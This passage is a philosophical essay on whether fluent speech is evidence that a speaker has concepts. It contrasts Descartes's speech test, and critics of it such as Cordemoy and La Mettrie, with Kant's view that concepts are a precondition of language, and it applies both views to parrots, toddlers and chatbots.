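# Whether fluent language shows that a speaker has concepts: the Cartesian view and the prerequisite view

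## What it means to have a concept, and the two views of language

A concept is what a thinker uses to think of things as being of a certain kind or having a certain property, and to combine that thought with others. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either in other thoughts. Philosophers have long disagreed about how concepts relate to language. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes took the ability to answer whatever anyone says as a sure sign of thought. A later view, drawn from Immanuel Kant, holds that language depends on already having concepts. Defenders of either view rarely had to consider a fluent speaker whose grasp of concepts was in serious doubt until computer programs began to hold conversations.

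Suppose four speakers each say "that glass is fragile" about the same wine glass. A parrot says it because its owner rewards those sounds whenever a wine glass comes out of the cupboard. A toddler says it in her father's warning tone. An adult says it while wrapping the glass for the post. A chatbot writes it to a customer who has described the glass and asked how to ship it. The sentence alone can't show which of them has the concept FRAGILE (capitals mark concepts, and quotation marks mark words), since all four use the same sentence.

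Other behaviour would help show whether a speaker has the concept. A speaker who has it should be able to apply it to an eggshell or a sheet of thin ice, and withhold it from a cast-iron pan. The speaker should also expect that the glass will probably break if dropped. Such expectations matter more for FRAGILE than for, say, RED, because a glass can be fragile for a century without ever breaking, so a thinker needs some understanding of what *would* happen to it. If the parrot makes the same sounds at a plastic wine glass and never at an egg, that is evidence that it lacks the concept. If the toddler gives the warning and then hammers on the table with the glass, that is weaker evidence that she lacks it, since toddlers often do things they know they shouldn't. These tests aren't specific to machines. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk in cognitive science, points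 out that researchers have long asked the same question about animals, infants and patients with brain injuries.

The word "concept" has a looser and a stricter use. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers who study animals often mean only that an animal's responses generalise across a category. Philosophers and many psychologists also require that the thinker be able to use the representation in thinking. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l", but a listener can hear it without being able to think about either sound. Having a concept does not require getting all the facts right. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles is mistaken but is still thinking about arthritis. The encyclopedia therefore distinguishes the concept from the thinker's *conception*, which is the true and false information that goes with it.

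### Three accounts of having a concept

The most common view in cognitive science is that having the concept FRAGILE means having a mental representation, an inner symbol that stands for fragility and is used in thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example of Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben. Both beliefs contain a symbol for being taller, and their shared structure explains how together they can cause a third belief, that Dave is taller than Ben.

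Jerry Fodor's version of this account asks very little of behaviour. To have the concept DOG, Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, argued in 2004, is to be able to think about dogs "as such", and that is all. The qualification does real work. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, a person can think about Granny's favourite animals without thinking of them as dogs. Fodor also held, as Stainton and Viger (2000) report, that having one concept never requires having any other, so that a creature could in principle have FRAGILE and lack BREAK. That is hard to believe of FRAGILE in particular. The position still has defenders, among them Quilty-Dunn, who holds that concepts in principle require no particular mental abilities. (Fodor called this account "Cartesian". It is a theory of what having a concept is, and should not be confused with the Cartesian view of speech that this report examines.)

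The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a well-known objection. It can make good sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though its programmers know that it contains no representation with that content. If this is a real case of thinking, someone who looked for a matching inner symbol would miss it.

The ability account explains concepts without mental symbols. It holds that having the concept CAT is being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett, one of its defenders, argued that mental symbols only postpone the problem of explaining meaning. If a word in the head explains why "fragile" means something to a speaker, something must then explain why the word in the head means anything. Another attraction of the ability account is that it identifies abilities an experimenter can test.

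Fodor thought that having a concept could not be explained as an ability to sort things. If a warehouse puts a red sticker on everything fragile and on nothing else, a worker can sort every item correctly by sticker without thinking about breakage. Asking how the worker would sort without the stickers would reveal the difference, but Fodor argued that such tests cannot distinguish every pair of concepts. Every possible triangle is also a closed figure with three sides, so no sorting task, real or imagined, could separate someone who sorts by TRIANGLE from someone who sorts by TRILATERAL. A person counts as sorting by TRIANGLE because they have that concept in mind, and having the concept is what the ability to sort was supposed to explain.

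Fodor also argues from how concepts combine. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, so someone who is good at recognising each may still be bad at recognising a night-flying bluebird. Yet anyone who has the component concepts can think of such a bird. Both arguments are strong against the claim that having a concept *is* having the ability, but much weaker against using the ability as evidence of the concept. The warehouse case even suggests the next experiment.

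Christopher Peacocke, in the book *A Study of Concepts* (1992), tried to state the required abilities exactly. Each account of a concept, as Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, sets out, takes the form: concept F is the unique concept C to possess which a thinker must meet such-and-such a condition. Peacocke called this a possession condition. The clearest example is the concept AND. A thinker has it if there is exactly one concept C for which the thinker finds these steps compelling, because of their form:

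- from *p* and *q*, infer *p C q*
- from *p C q*, infer *p*
- from *p C q*, infer *q*

The thinker must also find the steps *primitively* compelling, which means that she does not accept them because of some other premise and need not check them against anything else. The condition then fixes what C means, because C must stand for whatever makes all three steps lead from truth to truth. If *p* and *q* are both true, *p C q* has to be true, or the step that introduces C would fail. If either is false, *p C q* has to be false, or one of the steps that remove C would lead from a truth to a falsehood. Only the truth table for "and" meets these requirements.

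Having the concept RED requires meeting a different sort of condition, which includes being disposed to judge that something is red on seeing it in the right circumstances. The condition for FRAGILE is harder to state. A glass packed in foam is fragile but would survive being struck, so the condition can't just be a willingness to infer "this would break if someone struck it" from "this is fragile". Adding "in normal conditions" to the inference helps, but a toddler would then need some notion of normal conditions to have the concept.

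In *Unpacking a dog*, a review of Peacocke's book, Fodor objected that nobody has a principled way to distinguish the inferences that belong to having a concept from the beliefs that people with the concept tend to hold. Even the inference from "dog" to "animal" is doubtful, since dogs might turn out to be Martian robots, and someone who discovered this would reject the inference but still think about dogs. Peacocke's method looks convincing for AND, but it is much less clear how far it extends beyond logic.

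On all three accounts, the adult has the concept and there is little reason to credit the parrot with it. The accounts differ over the toddler and the chatbot. Fodor could allow that the toddler has FRAGILE if she can think of things as fragile at all. Hanna, in *What Are Concepts?*, requires more. A thinker must be able to recognise the things in question, be aware of some of what the concept contains, and draw inferences from it. Toddlers who can only recognise the things have what Hanna calls "proto-concepts". The chatbot can produce many of the inferences, which an ability theorist should count in its favour, while a representation theorist would want to know what is going on inside it.

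### The generality constraint

Many philosophers who disagree about what it means to have a concept still accept one structural test, the generality constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, a person who can think that the glass is fragile and that the suitcase is heavy must be able to think that the glass is heavy and that the suitcase is fragile. The person need not believe these further thoughts.

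In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau quote Evans's picture of each thought as the point where two series of thoughts cross. One series keeps the thing fixed (the glass is fragile, the glass is heavy, the glass is wet), and the other keeps the property fixed (the glass is fragile, the suitcase is fragile, the ice is fragile). A thinker with ten concepts of things and ten of properties can have a hundred such thoughts, and one more property concept adds another ten. The parrot, by contrast, has one response to one kind of scene, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that the response has one part for the glass and another for the fragility.

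Evans limited the constraint to suitable combinations, so a thinker who knows that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that it may be an ideal that human thought only approximates. Clapp and Duhau argue that the constraint is only a template until someone specifies what kind of ability it requires, what it is to entertain a thought, and how many of the combinations a thinker must manage. Strict readings have interesting consequences but may exclude ordinary people, while lax readings are plausible but exclude very little. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version and for a weaker one. Carruthers (2012) argues that the well-motivated versions support the claim that even invertebrates have genuine concepts.

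The constraint is also easy to misapply to language, because it concerns thoughts, and sentences are easier to produce than thoughts. A short program with ten nouns and ten adjectives can print a sentence for each of the hundred pairings, and nobody would say that it has any concepts. Recombining words is therefore weak evidence that a speaker has concepts, until there is some reason to think that the speaker is doing more than that.

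### Fluency and full language use

*Fluency* here means producing grammatical, relevant and varied language in response to what others say. The term describes behaviour and leaves open what produces it. *Full language use* means using words to say or ask something, and meaning it. The adult is capable of both and the parrot of neither. The toddler is not yet fluent, but may well mean what she says. The chatbot is fluent, and the dispute is over whether it is also capable of full language use.

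That dispute is possible because of how engineers build chatbots. A large language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple connected units whose behaviour depends on numerical weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network receives text, often trillions of words, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before, P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors. A mechanism called attention lets the network use relevant earlier tokens, so that in "the student chose the class because it was easy" it can connect "it" with "class". The pretrained network continues text well but does not reliably hold a conversation. In post-training, engineers train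 it further on example exchanges and then on people's rankings of its answers. To write a reply, the finished model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text.

The model could have a concept of fragility even though that description leaves it out. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from such a description that the model lacks the concept. This inference ignores the later training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that the model has the concept, so someone still has to examine the trained model.

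Philosophers also disagree about whether the chatbot's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* that words have literal meaning only given certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Others, whose work Millière and Buckner survey, reply that a model's words can get their reference from the people who wrote the training text, much as a person can refer to Aristotle with a name picked up from others. Even if this reply is right, it may not show that the model uses language in the full sense. A sentence can be meaningful even when whatever produced it means nothing by it, as when a machine prints "That glass is fragile" on a label.

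Robert Brandom asks what separates a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" at red things from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances (quoted by Wanderer in *Parrots*). His answer is that the person grasps what follows from the claim.

### One thesis about evidence, another about dependence

The *Cartesian view* is that fluent, appropriate language is good or conclusive evidence of thought, and so of concepts. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable such language is from a speaker with concepts than from one without. If it were a thousand times more probable, hearing it should multiply one's odds that the speaker has concepts by a thousand. Those odds should stay the same if it were equally probable either way. The conclusive version of the view implies that speakers without concepts never produce such language.

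On the *prerequisite view*, having concepts is a condition of full language use and does not come from it. This is not directly a claim about evidence. To assess it, one has to know what kind of priority it asserts, and the wine glass illustrates three kinds. The glass was fragile before it broke, so its fragility comes first in time. Its fragility also helps to explain why it broke, so it comes first in explanation. But being fragile consists in being apt to break, so an account of what fragility *is* has to mention breaking, and breaking comes first in the order of what constitutes what.

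The prerequisite view is chiefly that meaning something by "fragile" consists partly in thinking of a thing as fragile. It also holds that language use does not explain why a thinker has concepts in the first place. It does not require people to acquire every concept before its word. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people get the concept PURGATORY from books and sermons. A defender of the view can accept this because a listener must already have other concepts to follow the sermon.

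The claim that nobody means anything without concepts and the claim that fluent talk is a good sign of them can both be true, and Descartes arguably held both. One can also keep the first claim but treat fluency as weaker evidence, if something has turned up that can produce fluent talk in another way. Similarly, smoke depends on fire, so a haze over the trees is good evidence of fire. Once someone brings in a fog machine, smoke still depends on fire, but a haze is weaker evidence of it. Fluency corresponds to the haze, full language use to the smoke, and concepts to the fire.

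The real rival to the prerequisite view is the *language-first view*, on which a thinker has concepts only by mastering a language. Donald Davidson and Wilfrid Sellars are among the philosophers associated with it. It makes concepts depend on language, rather than language on concepts, so the two views cannot both be true of the same concepts. The language-first view is compatible with the Cartesian one, since anyone who thinks concepts come with mastery of a language has good reason to take fluent speech as a sign of them. Facts about timing do not settle the dispute between the language-first and prerequisite views. Suppose a child who cannot yet speak handles glasses with care but bangs her spoon freely. On the prerequisite view, the natural explanation is that she has the concept but lacks the word. A language-first philosopher can answer that she has something simpler than a concept,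 and the argument then returns to how much a thinker must be able to do to have a concept.

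## Descartes's argument from speech to thought

Descartes argued in *A Discourse on Method* (1637) that a living body is a kind of machine. He thought that food turns into blood, which gives off "animal spirits", a very fine vapour that rises to the brain and runs through the nerves to move the muscles. This lets a body react to what it sees and hears, and move in all the ways ours does when the will isn't directing it. If someone built a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape, he claimed, nobody could tell that it differed in nature from the animal. But two tests would always distinguish a machine in human form from a real person.

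### The speech test and the action test

Descartes concedes that a machine could utter words, even words that suit what someone does to it. It might ask what a visitor wanted if he touched it in one place, and cry out that it was hurt if he touched it in another. But he argues that it could not hold a conversation, because it could not vary its words to reply fittingly to whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. His concession that a machine could utter words was realistic for its time. According to *Phonetics and speaking machines*, seventeenth-century engineers made various attempts at fully automatic speaking devices, and even had a model for one with an unlimited vocabulary.

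Descartes could allow for a machine on a shop counter that says "That glass is fragile" whenever a customer picks up a wine glass. But if the customer asks whether the glass would travel better packed with sand, the machine's one sentence doesn't answer her. If she mentions that she wants the glass to break, because it is for a fight scene in a play, the sentence is a suitable reply only by luck.

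The action test covers everything else people do. Descartes says that machines might do many things as well as we do or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show that they acted from the arrangement of their organs and not from knowledge. A clock made of wheels and weights, for example, keeps time better than any person can. He reasons the same way about animals that outdo us at one task but do badly at others. If their skill came from reason, he argues, they would have more reason than we do and would outdo us at everything. That last step is weak, because a person with reason can also excel at one task and do badly at another, as an excellent surgeon may be a terrible cook.

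In the *Discourse*, Descartes offers both tests as ways to distinguish machines that imitate people from real people. He claims that a machine would fail them. Showing that anyone who passes must have a mind requires a further argument.

### The argument from finite parts

Descartes waits until the action test to explain why a machine must fail. He says that reason is a "universal instrument" that can be used on every occasion, while bodily organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He concludes that it is "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough different organs to act in all the circumstances of life as our reason lets us act. Conversation is one of those circumstances, so the explanation should hold for speech too. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument for speech is as follows.

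1. A machine does whatever it does because of how its parts are arranged.
2. Each kind of response needs its own arrangement of parts.
3. Conversation is open-ended, with no limit on the kinds of remark a speaker may have to answer.
4. So it is practically impossible for a machine to have enough parts to answer aptly whatever anyone says.
5. So whatever does answer aptly is not acting from the arrangement of its parts alone.
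6. Whatever is not acting from the arrangement of its parts alone is acting from reason.
7. So apt speech shows reason.

Here, "morally impossible" means that no sensible person should expect to meet a conversing machine, though such a machine would not be a contradiction. Earlier in the *Discourse*, Descartes describes morally certain matters as those that nobody could doubt without being extravagant, and he distinguishes this certainty from metaphysical certainty. Step 6 comes from his wider philosophy, which holds that the reasoning soul cannot arise from matter and that God has to create it separately.

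### Counting the answers

Descartes gave no figures for his premise about parts, but a simple calculation can supply some. Suppose a machine stores an answer to every remark it might hear. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are (10⁴)²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible strings of twenty words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Most of those strings are gibberish, and the machine could answer all of them with "I beg your pardon?" Suppose, then, that only 100 of the 10,000 words could sensibly come next at each point. That still leaves 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, remarks. A human body contains about 10²⁸ atoms, so a machine of that size storing one answer per atom could hold only a trillionth of the answers it needed. The right answer also depends on what came before. "And the other one?" needs a different reply after a question about glasses than after a question about grandmothers.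 The machine would therefore need answers for sequences of remarks, and two twenty-word remarks in a row bring the total back to 10⁸⁰.

So nobody could build a machine that converses by looking up whole answers, though the philosopher Ned Block later imagined one to attack behavioural tests of intelligence. But the arithmetic does not rule out a machine that works out its answers. Blaise Pascal built one for addition in the 1640s, while Descartes was still alive. It had a numbered wheel for each digit, and a wheel that turned past nine moved its neighbour on by one. Six such wheels, with a seventh for the final carry, can add any of the 10¹² pairs of whole numbers below a million, with no separate part for each pair.

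Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that every response needs its own part. Descartes may have meant only that every *kind* of task needs its own mechanism, so that wheels for adding are no help in playing the flute. This was a reasonable belief about the machines of his day. But in the twentieth century Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post worked out the general theory of computation, which showed how a finite system can generate an unlimited range of outputs (Carchidi 2024, *Creative Minds Like Ours?*). Turing also described a single machine that can carry out any computation, given the right instructions. Such a machine is close to what Descartes meant by a universal instrument, and it acts only from the arrangement of its parts.

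A defender of Descartes can reply that using sentences appropriately is harder than producing endless new ones. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* (2026), which draws on Noam Chomsky's reading of Descartes, distinguishes the power to form new structures by rule from the use of that power in ways that suit a situation without being fixed by it. On this reading, computation theory accounts for the power, but the speech test was always about the use. Finding the one remark in 10⁴⁰ that helps the customer with her glass takes a different ability from pairing nouns with adjectives.

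The reading fits the text, since Descartes emphasizes *fitting* replies, but it abandons his original argument. He had ruled out conversing machines because they would need too many arrangements. If a finite device can generate its answers, the number of answers doesn't rule out such a machine. Descartes would have to show that no procedure could pick out apt replies, and the *Discourse* contains no argument for that. Chatbots now pick out apt replies by a finite procedure.

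### Parrots, deaf people and "the dullest of men"

Descartes uses the same tests to distinguish people from animals, and he rejects the explanation that animals have thoughts and lack only the organs to express them. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words, but they cannot speak in a way that shows they understand them. People born deaf, whom he takes to lack the organs that others use for speech, invent their own signs, which those who spend time with them learn. So having speech organs is neither sufficient nor necessary for expressing thoughts.

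This comparison is well designed, and it rules out the idea that animals don't speak because they lack a suitable mouth. But it doesn't show that the cause is a lack of reason, because people might also have a special capacity for language, separate from their general intelligence, that parrots don't share.

The same possibility is a problem for Descartes's argument about the dullest people. He notes that animals of one species differ in ability, as people do, and that some are easier to teach than others. He also thinks speaking takes very little reason, since no one is too stupid to do it. So if animals had even a little reason, the cleverest ape or parrot ought to talk as well as the most stupid child. None does, and he concludes that animals have no reason at all.

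Descartes's argument treats reason as a single quantity and assumes that anyone with a little of it will talk. If talking depends on a separate capacity, an ape could reason better than a small child and still never say a word. A skill that nearly everyone acquires, whatever their intelligence, seems more likely to come from a separate capacity than from general reason. Also, not every human being talks or signs. Some people with severe disabilities never do, and an argument from "no speech" to "no reason" would apply to them as well.

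### What the letters add

Descartes came back to the subject in his letters, most fully in one of November 1646 to William Cavendish, Marquess of Newcastle. He writes that only one sort of outward action could show an observer that a body is more than a self-moving machine and contains a soul with thoughts. The action has to meet three conditions.

- It consists of words *or other signs*, so the signing of deaf people counts.
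- The signs concern matters that come up. This excludes parrots but includes the mad, whose talk is about particular topics even when it doesn't follow reason.
- The signs do not express a passion, such as fear, hope or joy. This excludes cries of pain, and also whatever people can train animals to do.

Descartes gives the example of a magpie trained to say "hullo" when its mistress approaches. She can teach it this only by giving it a treat each time, so the word expresses the bird's hope of being fed. Similarly, a parrot that says "that glass is fragile" for a reward is expressing its hope of getting the reward.

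English translators differ over the condition about topics. Jonathan Bennett's version requires the signs to have *reference* to things that come up, while the version in Appalachian State University's *Descartes on the significance of language* requires them to be *relevant* to particular topics. The difference matters if speech is to serve as evidence of thought, because a listener can usually tell whether a remark is relevant, but judging whether the speaker is referring to anything is much closer to judging whether the speaker thinks.

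Descartes also explains to Newcastle why other clever behaviour is not good evidence of thought. People often walk and eat without thinking about it. They throw out their hands when they fall, even if they have resolved not to, and sleepwalkers are said to have swum across rivers in which they would have drowned awake. If people can do such things without thinking, an animal's doing them is poor evidence that it thinks. This reasoning is sound, but it also applies to some speech. People answer "fine, thanks" without thinking, and some talk in their sleep. Only varied and responsive speech can therefore support his argument.

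Descartes called speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body" in a letter to the English philosopher Henry More in February 1649. His test was supposed to detect thought itself, whereas Turing offered his conversational test as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. In the same letter, Descartes granted that nobody can prove animals don't think, because the human mind cannot reach into their hearts. In 1637 he had written that their failure to speak proved they had no reason at all, but by 1649 he treated it as only probable evidence that they don't think, even though he considered speech certain evidence of thought.

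Descartes gives Henry More several reasons for thinking that animals probably lack thought. He argues that people can make automata that move without thinking, so nature should be able to make better ones, and that worms and flies are more likely to be machines than to have immortal souls. He had used a similar argument with Newcastle, saying that if some animals had thought then all would, and that this is not credible of oysters and sponges. The argument about souls will persuade only someone who believes that thought requires an immortal soul and that either all animals have one or none do. Descartes says his main reason is that nobody has ever observed an animal using real speech.

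Experience similarly supported Descartes's confidence that speech is a sign of thought. In 1649, every fluent speaker anyone had met was human, so speech would have been excellent evidence of thought even without his argument about parts. But this support lasts only as long as all fluent speakers are human.

### A follower and a critic

Géraud de Cordemoy, a French follower of Descartes, applied the test to other people in *A Philosophical Discourse Concerning Speech* (1668). He starts from the certainty of his own mind and resolves to credit the bodies around him with souls only if they do something that organs alone could not explain. Eating, sleeping and getting out of the cold don't qualify. He is more impressed when they leave food and shelter and run towards almost certain destruction. Their talk finally convinces him. He allows that an engine of pipes and wind might pronounce words,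 but always in the order its maker had fixed. He holds that to speak is to respond to the words one hears, "to utter others to their purpose", rather than to repeat them.

He then describes how people, when he talks with them, give him ideas that are new to him and bear on what he already had in mind. Sometimes he finds out that they meant to deceive him. He can also agree with some of them to give a word a new meaning, and afterwards only those who made the agreement seem to understand it. This last idea is his best, because if two friends decide over dinner to call the wine glass "the bishop", no one can have prepared remarks that use the word in that sense.

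Cordemoy calls his reasons for believing in other minds "infallible", but they are not. He compares people with a machine that takes no account of what anyone says to it, whereas even the machine in Descartes's *Discourse* responds to touch. Showing that Cordemoy's machine can't hold a conversation doesn't prove that no machine could.

Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, thought that something mechanical could speak. *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines* (Gunderson, 1964) describes how he discussed teaching an ape to speak in his book *L'Homme machine*. He also suggested that someone might one day build a talking man, as the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had built a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck. He wanted the ape to be neither too young nor too old, to have an intelligent face, and to study with Johann Conrad Amman, who had taught deaf pupils to speak,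 read and write.

Descartes had argued that deaf people invent signs without a teacher, so an ape that lacked only a voice should do the same. La Mettrie would have disputed the comparison, because he believed that Amman's pupils got their ideas from their lessons. Observing people who grow up without a language could help settle this factual disagreement. La Mettrie had no design for a talking machine, and Descartes could say that the mechanical duck and flute player each do one thing, and that even a large collection of such devices would not be able to talk.

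La Mettrie did see a weakness in the argument, though. He held that thought is a property of suitably organised matter, so a machine that really talked could also really think. This contradicts step 6, which treats acting from reason and acting from the arrangement of one's parts as alternatives. Anyone who believes that people think with their brains has to reject step 6 too. If a brain is a finite arrangement of parts and its owner can converse, then step 4 is false of human beings. Speech may still be good evidence of thought, but the reason would have to be that mechanisms that converse usually do so by thinking. Descartes never argued for that, and relied instead on the claim that no mechanism could converse.

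La Mettrie also denied that speech is the only good sign of thought. To him, a dog that slinks about looking ashamed after biting its master seemed to feel remorse, and he pointed out that we also judge other people's remorse by outward signs.

### Ideas before words

In all these passages Descartes writes about thought and reason, and does not discuss concepts as such. His notion of thought is also very broad. He tells More that human sensation includes thought, so a toothache might count as a thought. A speaker could have thoughts in that sense without having concepts.

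The argument shows that a speaker has concepts only if we add the premise that apt speech expresses thoughts that use concepts. For example, someone who says that the glass is fragile and the suitcase isn't, and means it, is thinking with the concept FRAGILE. Given this premise, apt speech shows that the speaker has concepts, though not necessarily a good grasp of them. If the speech of the mad is also a sign of thought, even though it doesn't follow reason, then speech shows that someone is thinking, but not that they are thinking well. This fits badly with the *Discourse*, where Descartes says that the machine lacks reason that serves on every occasion.

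In another letter, written in February 1647 to Pierre Chanut, a French diplomat in Sweden, Descartes explained that when we learn a language, we connect the sight or sound of words, which are material things, "with their meanings, which are thoughts". Afterwards the word and the thought each bring the other to mind. In August 1641 he had answered an anonymous critic who objected to his view that a child can have the idea of a triangle before seeing one. Descartes stood by the view, replying that the objection rested only on Aristotle's authority and that he trusted Aristotle less than reason.

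On this account, a person with no thoughts would have nothing to connect words to. Thought explains language and at least sometimes exists before it, so Descartes accepts a form of the prerequisite view as well as the Cartesian one. Cordemoy describes how a child might learn to connect words to thoughts. A small child runs after a horse, and the adults say "a fine horse" while he pats it and "a naughty horse" when it stamps and snorts. The child has to notice the horse, and the change in it, before he can work out what each word refers to. Cordemoy adds that people cannot agree on what a sign will mean unless they already have reason and thoughts.

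Hinzen (2014), in *What Is Un-Cartesian Linguistics?*, uses "Cartesian" for the view that thought comes first and language mirrors it, and leaves open how far Descartes himself held that view. Hinzen's term therefore refers to a claim about how language depends on thought, not about whether language is evidence of thought.

If thought comes first, however, a creature might have thoughts and never express them. Three weeks before he wrote to Newcastle, Descartes joked to Chanut about a belief that monkeys could speak if they wished, but keep quiet so that nobody will make them work. He needs a reason to deny that animals have unexpressed thoughts, and he argues that dogs and other animals let us know their passions, and would let us know their thoughts too if they had any. But a dog can whine from hunger without inventing a sign, whereas a creature with no language would have to invent one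 before it could tell anyone that the glass is fragile.

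## Kant's account of concepts as the precondition of language

Descartes took it for granted that people have thoughts, and asked how their speech reveals them. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), Immanuel Kant set out to explain what a mind has to do before it can think about an object at all. Philosophers who believe that language depends on concepts often draw on this book, although Kant says very little about language in it.

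### Intuitions and concepts

Kant thought that human knowledge needs two abilities. *Sensibility* supplies *intuitions*, his term for representations of particular things, such as the sight of this wine glass on this shelf. *Understanding* supplies concepts. An intuition relates directly to its object, while a concept relates to it only through some feature that other objects could share. For example, a person who thinks of the glass as fragile groups it with eggshells and thin ice.

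Kant holds that the ability to have intuitions and the ability to use concepts cannot replace each other: "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." He gives an example in his *Logic*, a handbook that his former student Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled from Kant's lecture notes and published in 1800. A man who has never come across houses sees one in the distance. He has an intuition of the same object as someone who knows that it is a dwelling, but he lacks the concept of a house, so he does not know what he is looking at, however good his eyesight.

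According to Kant, we can use concepts only to judge. To judge is to combine representations into a thought that can be true or false. In "All bodies are divisible", the concept DIVISIBLE applies to the concept BODY, and BODY applies in turn to things we see and touch. He therefore calls concepts "predicates of possible judgments". BODY is a concept because it can cover other representations, as it covers METAL in "every metal is a body". Kant says "possible" because someone who has a concept must be able to use it in judgements she has not yet made. This requirement is close to the generality constraint that Evans proposed two centuries later.

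Kant also says that a concept serves as a rule. Anyone who takes something outside her to be a body must represent it as extended, impenetrable and having a shape. Anyone who thinks of a triangle is aware of combining three straight lines by a rule that would always produce such a figure. By the same reasoning, someone who takes a glass to be fragile must represent it as something a knock could break. This puts Kant nearer to the ability account of concepts than to Fodor's. Although Kant calls concepts representations, a mental symbol that never guided anyone's thinking in this way would not be a concept for him.

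### How impressions become a judgement

The senses deliver impressions one after another, and the mind has to put them together. Kant calls this *synthesis*, and in the first edition he divides it into three parts. A shopkeeper counting twelve glasses into a crate has to take in each glass as it comes (apprehension) and keep the earlier ones in mind as he goes on (reproduction). He also has to recognise that "seven" continues the same count in which the last glass was "six" (recognition in a concept). Kant argues that someone who forgot he was adding each unit to the ones before would never know that he was producing a total. The third part requires a concept because the twelve separate glances form one count only if the shopkeeper grasps what he is doing.

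All of this has to happen in one mind. If one person counts six glasses and another counts six more, starting again at one, nobody has counted twelve. Kant calls the unity that counting needs the *unity of apperception*, where "apperception" means self-consciousness. He writes that "It must be possible for the 'I think' to accompany all my representations." The "I think" only has to be possible, so the shopkeeper may have his mind entirely on the glasses, as long as he could recognise each step as his own.

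Kant knew that minds also connect things by habit. Someone who often handles cinnabar, a heavy red ore, will come to think of weight when they see the colour. Words bring things to mind in this way too, and Kant points out that the same word suggests different things to different people. He does not count these associations as judgements. Association alone would allow a person to say only that he feels weight when he holds up a body. If he says "The body is heavy", he claims that the weight belongs to the body, whatever his own state. Kant thinks the word "is" expresses this claim.

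The adult is making a claim that someone else can contradict, whereas the parrot with the wine glass has only connected a sight with some sounds. A Kantian would have to decide whether a chatbot makes claims as the adult does or only forms connections as the parrot does.

Kant lists twelve forms of judgement, in four groups of three, and claims that each corresponds to a *category*, a very general concept that people need for thinking of any object. Categories turn a combination of impressions into the thought of an object. For example, logic alone doesn't determine which concept should be the subject of a judgement, since one can say "All bodies are divisible" or "Something divisible is a body". Bringing BODY under the category of substance settles that the body is the thing and its divisibility a property. The "if … then" form of judgement corresponds to the category of cause and effect.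 The concept FRAGILE draws on both categories, because a fragile glass is a lasting thing that a blow would cause to break.

Kant argues that the category of cause cannot come from experience. We have seen glasses break when people dropped them, but a cause is supposed to make its effect necessary, and no number of broken glasses can show that. David Hume had traced the idea of necessity to habit. Kant replied that habit could not justify pure mathematics or the general part of physics, which are sciences we already possess. His reply is less persuasive now that physicists have given up some of what he considered certain about nature, though his point that experience never shows necessity still stands.

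### The spruce, the willow and the linden

Most concepts are not categories. People get the concept TREE, for example, from experience, and Jäsche's *Logic* briefly describes how. Someone sees a spruce, a willow and a linden. She *compares* them and notices that their trunks, branches and leaves differ. She then *reflects* on what they have in common, namely a trunk, branches and leaves. Finally, she *abstracts* from the size and shape of these parts and arrives at the concept of a tree. Abstraction alone could not produce the concept, because it only leaves things out.

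The description looks circular. To notice that the trunks differ, she has to pick out the trunks, so she seems to have the concept TRUNK already. If she got that concept by comparing trunks, she must have compared them in some respect, such as their bark, and the concept BARK needs a source too. The description also doesn't explain why she compared these three things and ignored the lamp post beside them. If she had already sorted the three as one kind of thing, she had the concept TREE, or something very like it, before she began.

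Kant can partly explain how someone could compare trees before she has concepts such as TRUNK. In his example, a man looking at a house can see the windows without knowing what windows are. Similarly, she could follow a trunk with her eyes, and see that it is thicker than the next one, without thinking of either as a trunk. She might well include a lamp post at first and end up with a concept of upright things, because the procedure doesn't guarantee that her first attempt will produce TREE.

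Going from seeing a feature to thinking of it as general still requires a further step, which Kant discusses in a note in the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He says that to think of red in general is to think of a property that different things could have, each combining it with other properties. Someone can have the concept RED only if she can already think of red as combined with something else, as in a red apple or a red coat. General concepts therefore depend on synthesis, which in Kant's theory follows the categories. Lu-Adler (2023), in *Kant on Language and the (Self-)Development of Reason*, adds that Kant may have counted identity and difference among these basic concepts, and nobody could compare trees without some grasp of sameness and difference.

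A person can compare the trees without already having the concept TRUNK, but seems to need the concepts THING, PROPERTY, SAME and DIFFERENT. If people could get those concepts only by comparing things, nobody could make a first comparison.

### Original acquisition

Kant held that people acquire these basic concepts rather than being born with them, but he denied that they derive them from experience. In 1770 he wrote that the mind acquires them by attending to its own actions on the occasion of an experience. In 1790 he called this *original acquisition*, a phrase from writers on natural law, who used it for coming to own something that had never had an owner. On this account, the mind produces the concept of cause out of itself rather than receiving it from objects or from its maker, although Kant grants that the *ground* of this ability is innate.

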